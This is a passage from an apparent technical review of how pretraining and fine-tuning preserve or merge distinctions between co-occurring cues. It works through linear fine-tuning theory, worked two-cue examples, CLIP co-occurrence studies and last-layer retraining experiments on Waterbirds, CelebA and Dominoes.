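Features are most likely to compete when their cues are correlated, and pretraining data contain many correlated cues. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, show how this can affect a network that is later reused. They first trained a small linear model on a task that depended on only one of two cues. When the cues were uncorrelated, the model gave the other cue no weight. As the correlation approached 1, it weighted both equally, so its single feature blended the two.

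They found a similar effect with photographs. A network that had learned to tell dogs from cats could also tell camels from beds, with high accuracy and no further training. Mohamud and Brink suggest that people mostly photograph dogs and camels outdoors, and cats and beds indoors. If so, the network had partly learned to tell outdoor photographs from indoor ones.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured the consequences of such correlations for CLIP. They counted how often pairs of words share a caption in LAION-400M, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair:

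PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

PMI is zero when two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they occur together less often. Because it corrects for how common each word is, a low value does not simply mean that one of the words is rare.

The researchers generated 200,000 images, each showing an object for CLIP to name alongside something else. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) correlated strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.97). Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely companion into an ordinary photograph had a similar effect, with a gap of 10 points. A larger CLIP model narrowed the gap on the generated images only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. The weakness carried over to LLaVA,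 which answers questions about images using CLIP's features, with a gap of about 15 points on two standard tests.

Fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap on such photographs to 1 point but barely changed the pattern on the generated images. A model can apparently learn to handle one kind of unusual combination without separating the concepts in general.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reach the more favourable conclusion that CLIP learns about objects independently, even though some of them co-occur far more than others. They tested CLIP on captioned photographs from standard datasets, choosing examples whose objects never all appear together in its training data. CLIP found the photograph that matched a caption about as well for these examples as for familiar combinations.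 Its success depended on how often each object, counted separately, appeared in the training data.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In a photograph with three or more objects, some pairs may have appeared together in training even if the whole group never did. Finding a matching photograph is also easier than naming one object while another competes with it, because a single distinctive object may be enough to identify the right photograph. Most plausibly, CLIP largely separates familiar objects but is somewhat less accurate when they appear in unusual combinations.

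Correlations may also affect where a network places its features. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks gave overlapping directions to words that tend to occur together, because each word then reinforces the signal for the other. If the same happens to a pair of cues in a large model, the difference vector between them shrinks. Two vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart when they are at right angles, but 0.45 apart when their cosine similarity is 0.9. A probe might still tell such cues apart, but their effects on the activations would be mostly the same.

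Whether a language model represents a relation linearly also depends on how often the related terms appear together in its training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear transformation could map the model's representation of the subject to its answer, and whether they could use that transformation to change the answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. This worked almost perfectly once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference how early in training they appeared together.

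"France" and "Paris" must appear together for the model to learn how they are related, whereas competing cues like the coin and the wall must sometimes appear apart for the model to learn to separate them. But the thresholds suggest that a handful of web pages where two cues appear apart would probably not be enough to give each a clean linear direction.

### Which cues is pretraining likely to separate?

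The evidence supports a rough ordering of cues, although researchers have measured only part of it directly.

| Kind of cue | How well pretraining is likely to separate it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Common visual properties, such as colour, shape, position and background | Well, but not completely | Measured in several families of vision encoder |
| Rare combinations of familiar things | Fairly well, with errors rising as the pairing becomes more unusual | Accuracy measured; separate directions inferred |
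| Cues found only in the task environment, such as the end of a game level | Poorly, except for any familiar parts | Inferred from small networks |
| Abstract pairs, such as what a person wants and what they approve of | Uncertain, with considerable overlap likely | Inferred from other kinds of value in language models |

For cues found only in the task environment, the closest experiment is another by Mohamud and Brink. They placed two images of digits side by side and trained a network to name only the left one. When the two digits were unrelated, the network learned to ignore the right-hand image almost completely, but it still retained some information about that image. After the researchers retrained only the output layer to name the right-hand digit, accuracy was well above the 10% expected by chance. Even when they had set the network's initial weights for the right-hand image to zero,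 accuracy ranged from 19% to 69%, depending on the type of digits.

This fits Johnston and Fusi's expectation that a cue no task uses will leave a trace in the activations but not a clean direction of its own. The end of a CoinRun level is a mixed case. A pretrained encoder probably represents both walls and right-hand sides, since they are common in web images. But pretraining on photographs gives a network no reason to encode that this particular wall marks the end of the level, which is specific to the game.

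People sometimes want things they don't approve of, and an assistant that learns from their choices could follow either their wants or their approval. Separating such abstract cues therefore matters for alignment. The closest measurements compare moral and grammatical "good". In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. Human ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05), but in many open-weight language models they were clearly correlated, with *r* = 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B. That model gave a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

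The confusion went mainly from moral value to the other kinds of value. Moral content distorted the models' ratings of grammar and their estimates of the value of a watch or clock that happened to appear in the scene, while their moral ratings closely matched human ones. The researchers found a direction for each kind of value by subtracting the average activations for bad examples from those for good ones. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75.

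Cho and colleagues then intervened on the moral direction, reversing each sentence's position along it while the model rated prices. The correlation between the model's estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The model evidently had information about price, but moral value interfered with its estimates. The two cues were separable enough for researchers to suppress moral value and improve the price estimates, but the model did not keep them apart unaided.

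Models with only pretraining showed the same overlap in their activations, so later training did not cause it. The researchers suspect the overlap comes from the many uses of words such as "good". They found no relation to model size, but the largest closed models did not show the confusion in their ratings, so it is not inevitable.

None of this directly tests whether models separate wanting from approving. Text often describes people who want a cigarette but disapprove of smoking, which should help a model separate the two. But morality and grammar presumably vary independently in text as well, and many of the models still mixed them up.

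## What does fine-tuning do to a distinction that its data never shows?

Suppose pretraining has given a network separate representations of the coin and the end wall, and every screen in fine-tuning then shows both or neither. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, and nothing in its data rewards keeping the two cues apart. In the simplest model of fine-tuning, however, training can't alter the distinction, because the data provide no signal in the direction that separates the cues.

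Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse this model, which has two layers and no nonlinearity:

*f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*

The matrix *B* turns the input *x* into a list of features, *Bx*. The vector *v*, called the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *B* stands for the pretrained part of the network and *v* for the new output layer, which usually starts at zero or at random values because the task is new. For one training input *x* with target *y* and squared loss *L* = (*f*(*x*) − *y*)², the gradient for *B* is

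∂*L*/∂*B* = 2(*f*(*x*) − *y*) *v* *x*ᵀ

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this matrix from *B*. If a direction *u* is at right angles to *x*, then *x*ᵀ*u* = 0, so the matrix *v* *x*ᵀ maps *u* to zero and the step leaves *Bu* unchanged. With many training inputs, the gradient is a sum of such matrices, so *Bu* stays fixed for every *u* at right angles to all of those inputs.

If one number represents the coin and another the wall, the training inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The difference direction, (1, −1), is orthogonal to both. *B*(1, −1) is the network's features for a coin alone minus its features for a wall alone. Fine-tuning does not change this difference, however long it runs.

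For the same reason, fine-tuning can't create a distinction that pretraining didn't make. If *B*(1, −1) is zero at the start, it stays zero. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) relies on a similar fact, that in linear networks a feature at zero when pretraining ends stays there throughout fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same argument to explain why some features survive later training: data that don't vary along a feature produce no gradient along it, so they leave it unchanged.

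### A worked example with two cues

Suppose the only training input is (1, 1), its target is 1, and the head starts at zero. Let the pretrained matrix be *B* = diag(2, 1), so the first feature is twice the first cue and the second feature equals the second cue. Pretraining has given the cues orthogonal directions, but a change in the first cue moves the features twice as far as an equal change in the second.

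If *B* is frozen, only the head learns. It grows in the direction of *B*(1, 1) = (2, 1) until the output reaches 1, at *v* = (0.4, 0.2). The output is then 0.8 times the first cue plus 0.2 times the second. As with the linear classifier on an unchanged network, each cue's influence depends on the square of how far it moves the activations, and here the squares are 4 and 1.

If *B* learns too, the calculation needs one more step. Let *s* = *B*(1, 1) be the shared feature, the only one that the training data show. With very small training steps, *v* changes in proportion to *s*, and *s* changes in proportion to 2*v*, because the input (1, 1) has squared length 2. The solution is

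*s* = *s*₀ cosh(√2 *τ*), *v* = (*s*₀/√2) sinh(√2 *τ*)

where *s*₀ is the shared feature at the start and *τ* measures how far training has progressed. Training stops when the output *v*·*s* reaches 1, which means sinh(2√2 *τ*) = 2√2/|*s*₀|². Here |*s*₀|² is 5, so the shared feature has to grow by less than 4%. The final weights on the two cues are about 0.79 and 0.21, almost the same as with *B* frozen.

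Making *B* one hundred times smaller can represent training from scratch, which begins with small weights. The shared feature then has to grow 53-fold before the output reaches 1, but the difference feature, *B*(1, −1), doesn't grow at all.

| | Pretrained *B*, frozen | Pretrained *B*, fine-tuned | *B* 100 times smaller, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on first cue | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.506 |
| Weight on second cue | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.494 |
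| Length of shared feature | 2.24 | 2.32 | 1.19 |
| Length of difference feature | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.02 |
| Angle between the cues' vectors | 90° | 87° | 2° |

After fine-tuning, the difference feature is 96% as long as the shared feature in the pretrained network, but only 2% as long in the network that started small. Training did not erase the difference feature in either network, but in the latter it lengthened the shared feature until the difference was negligible by comparison. A probe could still decode both cues from noiseless activations, but random noise even a few per cent as large as the shared feature would make this difficult.

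The example also shows what the networks do when the cues conflict. Because the model is linear, its output for the first cue alone is

*f*(1, 0) = ½ *f*(1, 1) + ½ *f*(1, −1)

Training fixes *f*(1, 1) at the target. The other term depends on a feature that training did not change, combined with a head that was not fitted to that term. If the network acts whenever its output exceeds 0.5, the pretrained network follows the first cue, whether that is the coin or the wall.

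The small network splits its weight almost evenly, but only because both cues are equally strong in the input. When training starts from very small weights, each cue's influence is roughly proportional to the square of its strength in the input. If the wall's number were 3 instead of 1, about 90% of the output would come from the wall. An end wall covers many more pixels than a coin, so an agent trained from scratch may well rely more on the wall, although a cue's influence in a deep network doesn't depend on pixel count alone.

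### Why unchanged features can still cause mistakes

Kumar and colleagues focused more on the harm fine-tuning does than on what it preserves. Fine-tuning changes features along the directions present in its data and leaves other directions unchanged, which they call feature distortion. The head adapts to the changed features, so it gives wrong answers for inputs whose features haven't changed in the same way.

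This can happen with a single feature. Suppose the right answer is always 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and the pretrained feature is *x*₁ + *x*₂, so a head of 2 would be right for every input. In all the fine-tuning data, *x*₂ = 0. If the feature is frozen, the head has to reach 2 to fit the data, and the network is then right for every input. If both layers learn, the feature's weight on *x*₁ grows from 1 to 1.60 and the head stops at 1.25, which fits the data because 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. The feature's weight on *x*₂ is still 1, as it was after pretraining, so for the input (0, 1) the network now answers 1.25 instead of 2.

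Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a linear network fine-tuned from perfect pretrained features and a random head has some error on unfamiliar inputs at every moment of training, so stopping earlier can't eliminate it. Training only the head leaves no such error, provided the data are varied enough to determine the head.

They tested the prediction on image networks, using ten datasets whose images differ from those in fine-tuning. In one, Living-17, a network learns to recognise types of animal from some of their subtypes, such as black bears and sloth bears, and is then tested on other subtypes, such as brown bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 97.1% accuracy on the familiar subtypes and 77.8% on the unfamiliar ones. Training only the head gave 96.5% and 82.2%.

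| Average accuracy (%) | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Training only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Training the head, then the whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the head did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten sets of unfamiliar images. The two exceptions were datasets designed to closely resemble the original ones. As the theory predicts, full fine-tuning still did worse on average (61.3% against 67.1%) even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the best learning rate and stopping point.

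The advantage also depends on good pretrained features, because changing poor features does more good than harm. With an older pretrained network with worse features, full fine-tuning scored higher on Living-17's unfamiliar animals, 71% to 66%.

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which is to train the head on frozen features until it fits as well as it can, and only then fine-tune everything. Because the head starts fine-tuning near a good solution, little error remains to change the features. On Living-17, the features moved about a twentieth as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. In the one-feature example, the head would reach 2 before *B* began to learn, leaving no error to cause distortion.

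Training the head first may only delay the damage when the new task needs a feature that pretraining didn't supply. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, simulated a network that already had 20 useful features and had to learn one more from 4,000 examples. A head trained first compensates for the missing feature by putting the wrong weights on the old ones, which then change as the head readjusts. By the end, training the head first had distorted the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Letting the head learn much faster than the features throughout largely avoided this, as did penalising hidden weights for moving away from their pretrained values.

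On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that similar methods raised accuracy on unfamiliar animals from 77.7% to between 80.0% and 80.4%, while training the head first raised it to 82.6%. The results are compatible, because recognising animals probably needed few features that the pretrained network lacked, and because they kept the version of each network that did best on held-out familiar images. In the simulation, too, training the head first did well early on and deteriorated later.

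None of these methods determines which of two co-occurring cues the network uses. In the two-cue example, training the head first gives the cues weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and leaves no error, so the later stage changes nothing. This fully preserves the distinction, but the network relies on the first cue slightly more than it does under ordinary fine-tuning. The results in favour of frozen features assume that the training inputs vary in more directions than there are features, so that the data determine the head. In this example there are two features, but the inputs vary in only one direction. Any head with 2*v*₁ + *v*₂ = 1 therefore fits the data, including (0.5, 0), which uses only the coin, and (0, 1), which uses only the wall.

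### What the linear model leaves out

Real fine-tuning departs from the model in several ways, and each of them can change a distinction that the data never show.

The simplest is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Along directions in the training data, the gradient restores what the task needs. Along the difference direction, nothing does, so after many steps its length has shrunk by a factor of about

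exp(−learning rate × decay × steps)

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) puts typical decay values at around 0.05 and uses 0.1 in its own experiments. With a decay of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the exponent is −0.01 and the difference feature loses 1% of its length. With the same decay, a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 steps, the exponent is −2 and it loses 86%. Weight decay therefore removes little during short fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but long training at a high learning rate can remove almost everything that the data don't support. In the two-cue example, this would also gradually remove the preference for the first cue, because the split between the cues becomes more even as the difference feature shrinks.

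The same arithmetic applies to AdamW, a widely used training method that includes weight decay. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) shows that the weights it produces are a moving average of past updates, with older updates fading exponentially. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives the timescale of this fading as 1/(learning rate × decay), which is a million steps in the gentle case above.

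Networks can probably forget faster than weight decay alone would make them. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted test questions into the training data of language models and measured how long the models' advantage on those questions lasted. It disappeared faster than the accumulated weight decay implied. But they measured memory for particular texts during further training on varied data, and a general distinction, such as that between coin and wall, may last longer.

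The argument also requires updates to point along the training inputs. AdamW's updates don't do so exactly, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. Suppose the cues always have strengths 2 and 1 in training, so *B*(1, −2) should stay fixed. Each row of the gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), but the division brings it closer to a multiple of (1, 1), which changes *B*(1, −2). This problem doesn't arise if the two strengths are equal, as in the worked example.

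The training data may also be less clean than in the model. Sometimes an enemy hides part of the coin, or only part of the wall is in view. The labels "coin" and "wall" still match on these screens, but the network's activations vary a little along the difference direction, so the gradient there is no longer exactly zero. This variation could help preserve or erode the distinction, depending on how it relates to reward.

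Nonlinearity matters most. Many networks apply a ReLU after each layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, 2*c* + *e*), where *c* is 1 if the coin is present and *e* is 1 if the wall is. It distinguishes the two cues because it outputs 2 for the coin alone and 1 for the wall alone. If this output is unhelpful for the new task, then each time both cues appear, training lowers the weight on the coin, the weight on the wall and the unit's constant term by the same amount, until the output for that case reaches zero. The unit then computes max(0, *c* − 1), which is zero for all four combinations of cues. Its two weights still differ by 1, consistent with the linear argument, but its output no longer distinguishes the cues.

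The example shows that the linear guarantee applies to weights, not activations. It doesn't show that whole networks lose the distinction, because other units may still carry it. In a deep network, a layer's inputs also change as earlier layers train, so a direction that training leaves alone in that layer may stop corresponding to the same cue.

Fine-tuning also moves features for inputs outside the fine-tuning data. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar animals 89% as far as those of familiar ones. For satellite images, features moved further for images from Africa and Europe than for the North American images used in training. The linear model predicts some movement in these cases, because pictures of different bears, for example, have much in common. But the difference between changed and unchanged directions is much less sharp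 than in the two-cue example.

Fine-tuning can change the activations for two cues without merging them. If it adds the same vector to the activations for a coin and the activations for a wall, the difference between them stays the same. Some of the change in real networks is of this kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares language models before and after fine-tuning on narrow topics, and finds a consistent shift in their activations even on random web text. Adding more of that shift makes a model write about the fine-tuning topic. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking starts to write recipes. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data mostly removes the shift. These results show that narrow training affects unrelated inputs through shared weights, but they don't show that the distinctions among those inputs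 disappear.

*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) shows the milder outcome in a small nonlinear network. The network learned four classes and was then fine-tuned on only two. The features of the other two classes shifted along with those of the nearest class in the fine-tuning data, but the classes stayed easy to tell apart.

*On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features* (2023) fine-tuned image networks on a deliberately oversimplified task. Accuracy on the original images fell for every network and dataset tested, and the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions they use) dropped substantially in every layer. In the linear example, by contrast, the rank never falls, because the difference feature keeps its length. A network that can solve its new task with one very easy cue may therefore lose distinctions that the linear model would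 keep.

### Which cue does the network end up using?

The worked example suggests that the cue with the larger pretrained representation gets more of the weight. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for diagonal linear networks, where each input cue has its own weight in each of two layers, and the product of those two weights is the cue's coefficient in the output. (The full model uses two such pairs per cue, one for positive effects and one for negative.) The researchers pretrain the network, reset its second layer so that the output starts at zero, and fine-tune it until it fits the new data exactly.

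Usually many sets of coefficients fit the data. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning selects the set with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for cue *d* depends on a number *k_d*:

√*k_d* = 2*c*(1 + *λ*)(1 + √(1 + (*β_d*/*c*)²)) + *γ*²

Here *β_d* is the coefficient the cue had after pretraining. The number *c* is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, *λ* compares the scales of the two layers at that point, and *γ* is the value to which the second layer is reset. (Their derivation implies 2*γ*² in place of *γ*², which makes no difference when *γ* is zero.)

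For two co-occurring cues, the new coefficients *z*₁ and *z*₂ fit the data as long as they add up to the right total, say 1. The slope of the penalty for a coefficient *z* is ½ arcsinh(2*z*/√*k*). The total penalty is lowest when the two slopes are equal, because otherwise shifting a little weight from one cue to the other would reduce it. So *z*₁/√*k*₁ = *z*₂/√*k*₂, which means the weight splits in proportion to √*k*.

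Suppose that pretraining relied on the coin but not the wall, so their coefficients are 1 and 0, and let *λ* and *γ* be zero. With *c* = 0.1, √*k* is 2.21 for the coin and 0.40 for the wall. The fine-tuned network gives the coin 85% of the weight and the wall 15%, even though the fine-tuning data give no reason to prefer either. With *c* = 10, the values are 40.1 and 40.0, and the split is almost exactly even. When the initial weights are that large, pretraining can fit its task by changing them only slightly, so the resulting weights depend little on which cue it used.

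As *c* approaches zero, all the weight goes to the coin. Resetting the second layer to a large *γ* has the opposite effect, because it adds the same amount to both values of √*k*. The balance between the layers, *λ*, cancels out here as long as *γ* is zero, but it matters in richer tasks, where a smaller first layer makes the network more likely to use only a few of its pretrained features.

A preference inherited this way is useful only if pretraining relied on the intended cue. If it relied on the wall, the same formula gives the wall 85%. A pretrained model has also usually learned to use both cues for different purposes. If their coefficients are equal, the split is even, and the theory gives no reason to expect the intended goal.

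*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a version in which fine-tuning starts from the pretrained predictor instead of resetting the output to zero. In a limiting case, cues that pretraining used carry no penalty if they keep the same sign, while new cues carry the usual penalty. If pretraining used the coin to predict something good and the new task rewards reaching the coin, all the weight goes to the coin. If the coin had counted against an outcome in pretraining, using it positively would carry a penalty, and the weight could go to the wall instead. So the direction of a cue's earlier effect can matter as well as its size.

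Anguita and colleagues checked some of their predictions in a ResNet that they pretrained on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned on the remaining two, for fifty random choices of classes. Starting with smaller weights, overall or in the earlier layers, generally improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and so did shrinking the final layer after pretraining when the amount of data was moderate. With these changes, the last layer's activations occupied fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and the remaining dimensions largely matched pretrained ones. This supports the idea that weight scale affects how networks reuse features. But the two classes weren't paired cues, so the experiment doesn't test the 85-to-15 split. Fine-tuning that discards dimensions could also discard a difference direction.

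The theorem also can't be used to determine whether a network keeps the cues separate, because it assumes a diagonal network, in which each cue has its own feature. Real networks have connections in every layer that let both cues feed into the same features. In the earlier example, these connections are the off-diagonal entries of *B*, and they alone produced the near-even split and the 2° angle in the small network. If *B* has to stay diagonal, the weights end at 0.8 and 0.2 whether it starts at diag(2, 1) or diag(0.02, 0.01).

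## Do fine-tuned image classifiers still encode the cue they ignore?

Training a linear network on data in which two cues always match leaves the difference between them unchanged. Real image classifiers are deep and nonlinear, so only experiments can show whether they keep this difference too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, on Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and fine-tuned the whole network to distinguish land birds from water birds. For one version of the training set, they discarded the 240 images with mismatched backgrounds (out of about 4,800), so that bird type and background always matched.

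| How often bird and background matched in training | Worst-group accuracy (%), usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy (%), plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94 |

The network that had seen only matching pairs of birds and backgrounds got 38.4% of the hardest combination right, which is worse than guessing. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network scored 94% without further training, only slightly below the 95.5% scored by a network trained only on birds against grey. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the network's own output depended on the bird.

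The two scores are compatible because the network roughly adds up the effects of the two cues. In a network trained on Waterbirds, the output for a whole picture was close to the output for the bird alone plus the output for the background alone. Suppose a water bird adds 2 to the score for "water bird", while a water background adds 3 and a land background subtracts 3. A water bird then scores 5 on water, 2 on a grey background and −1 on land, so the network mislabels it as a land bird only when the background is land.

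"Ignore" is therefore too strong a word for what this network does with the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to name the background instead of the bird. When the cues always match, the two tasks have the same training labels, because every image labelled "water" shows both a water bird and water. The network trained to name the background was only 36.1% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background, so it followed the bird in most of those images. A network that followed only the background would have been almost perfect. If the two networks behave alike, both follow the background in one kind of mismatched image and the bird in the other. A model fine-tuned on cues that always co-occur need not rely on the same cue in every image.

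### Retraining only the last layer

Researchers can rarely remove a cue as cleanly as a pasted background, so Kirichenko and colleagues propose a more general test, last-layer retraining, which they call deep feature reweighting. They freeze everything below the classifier's last layer, discard that layer and fit a new one on a small set of images in which every combination of cues is equally common. The last layer is a linear function of the activations below it, so the new one is in effect a linear probe that also serves as the network's output. If the new classifier gets mismatched images right, the frozen activations must distinguish the cues.

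They applied it to a network fine-tuned only on matching birds and backgrounds, with slightly different training settings from before. A new last layer, fitted on balanced samples that included the mismatched images, raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, gave a similar result. The task there is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the misleading cue because few of the blond people are men. With no blond men at all in the first stage of training, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 21.7% to 89.0%. (The cues don't co-occur perfectly even then, since many of the women aren't blond.)

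There are too few balanced images to have taught the network about birds. Training every layer from scratch on balanced images gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.1% from retraining just the last layer of a network fine-tuned on the ordinary training set. The new last layer must have used features the network had already learned.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same test to compare training methods. One method, group DRO, minimises the error on whichever combination of label and misleading cue is currently worst. On Waterbirds it reached 90.7% worst-group accuracy, against 68.9% for ordinary training. After both networks got a new last layer, group DRO scored 89.9% and ordinary training 91.1%, so ordinary training had learned equally good features but its original last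 layer had given them the wrong weights.

Like any probe, the new last layer needs some examples in which the cues conflict. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no tendency for retraining itself to favour the intended cue. They varied how common mismatched examples were in training and in retraining, and retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Some earlier work had reported gains from retraining on equally unbalanced data, but these came mostly from indirect balancing, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong, many of which are mismatched.

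Hill and colleagues also tested for neural collapse, in which the activations for all the training examples of a class shrink towards a single point. A complete collapse would erase the difference between a water bird on water and a water bird on land. On four standard datasets, variation within classes fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, even with more than three times the usual training. Those datasets include mismatched examples, so the result may not hold when the cues always co-occur.

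### What networks without pretraining keep

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights on images called Dominoes, which stack one small picture on top of another. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version of the dataset. The label describes the bottom half, and the top digit matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

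When the two halves matched in every training image, the networks relied on the digit on top, and worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. A new linear classifier could still decode the bottom half accurately for the digits (99%) and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images were mismatched, it could decode all three almost as well as if the network had trained on the bottom half alone.

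A control experiment weakens the result for clothes. The researchers trained networks on the top digits alone, without the bottom half of the images, and then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom half. It scored 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Under perfect co-occurrence, only the network for the 7s and 9s had scored clearly higher than this control. Features that distinguish a 0 from a 1 are apparently enough to distinguish a coat from a dress, so a probe's success on the clothes doesn't show that the network learned anything about them. With 1% or 5% of images mismatched, the networks scored higher than the control in all three versions.

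Results were more favourable for a small network trained to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each with its own colour. When colour and class always matched, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but training a new last layer raised it to 77.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. A network trained on digits with uncorrelated colours reached 94.5%. There was no control like the one for Dominoes, so some of the 77.3% might come from general features for edges and strokes rather than from learning about digit shapes. Still, an agent trained from scratch on co-occurring cues may encode the cue it doesn't follow.

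### When training weakens a cue

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks from random weights on pictures that varied in shape, colour and texture, and compared what probes could decode before and after training. The untrained network is a useful baseline because it already passes on a good deal of information about its input. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the trained networks represented colour far better. When shape and texture predicted it equally well, they represented shape better. In both cases, the less well represented cue was sometimes harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

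They also built a task from lists of 32 ones and zeros, with an easy cue that a single linear layer could read and a hard one that required a nonlinear combination of inputs. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network already preferred the easy cue when that cue agreed only 80% of the time. Probes could decode the hard cue well only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. But probes could often read the individual inputs that made up the hard cue, with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept those inputs without combining them into the cue.

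The cars and trucks in Dominoes fit this pattern, because telling them apart takes several stages of processing. The network also learns the easy cue faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that when a misleading cue is common and strong, the part of the output that depends on it grows much faster, and the network tends to ignore the intended cue early in training.

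Pretraining removes much of this problem, because the features for the harder cue already exist. But fine-tuning can still make them worse. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, trace the damage to noise, meaning how often each cue disagrees with the label. In their linear model, the intended cue has noise of variance *η*_c² and the misleading cue has noise of variance *η*_s². The predictor with the lowest training error gives the intended cue a share of the weight equal to

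*α* = *η*_s² / (*η*_c² + *η*_s²)

and gives the rest to the misleading cue. If the misleading cue's noise has twice the standard deviation of the intended cue's, *α* is 0.8. If the noise levels are the other way round, it is 0.2.

Suppose the network has only one feature, a blend of the two cues in those proportions. To recover the full effect of the intended cue, a new last layer has to multiply the feature by 1/*α*. With *α* = 0.8, it multiplies by 1.25, and the misleading cue gets a weight of only 0.25. With *α* = 0.2, it multiplies by 5, and the misleading cue gets a weight of 4. In the second case, a small multiplier leaves the intended signal weak, while a large one adds a lot of irrelevant variation. A wider network has more room to keep the cues apart, but Ye and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise as long as the network has fewer features than inputs.

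Ye and colleagues tested this on pretrained networks by deliberately mislabelling images. In Waterbirds, the background disagrees with the label in about 5% of training images. When the bird always agreed with the label, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining from 93.2% to 95.0%. When the bird disagreed in 10% of images, fine-tuning lowered it from 93.1% to 87.6%. Fine-tuning already reduced accuracy when the bird disagreed in 6% of images, just above the background's error rate. The groups in these tests differ only in background, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. On a version of Dominoes, the effect of fine-tuning ranged from a gain of 6.7 percentage points to a loss of 12. Ye and colleagues propose freezing some of the pretrained features and training the rest. With a quarter of the features frozen, Waterbirds accuracy at the highest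 noise level was 92.4%.

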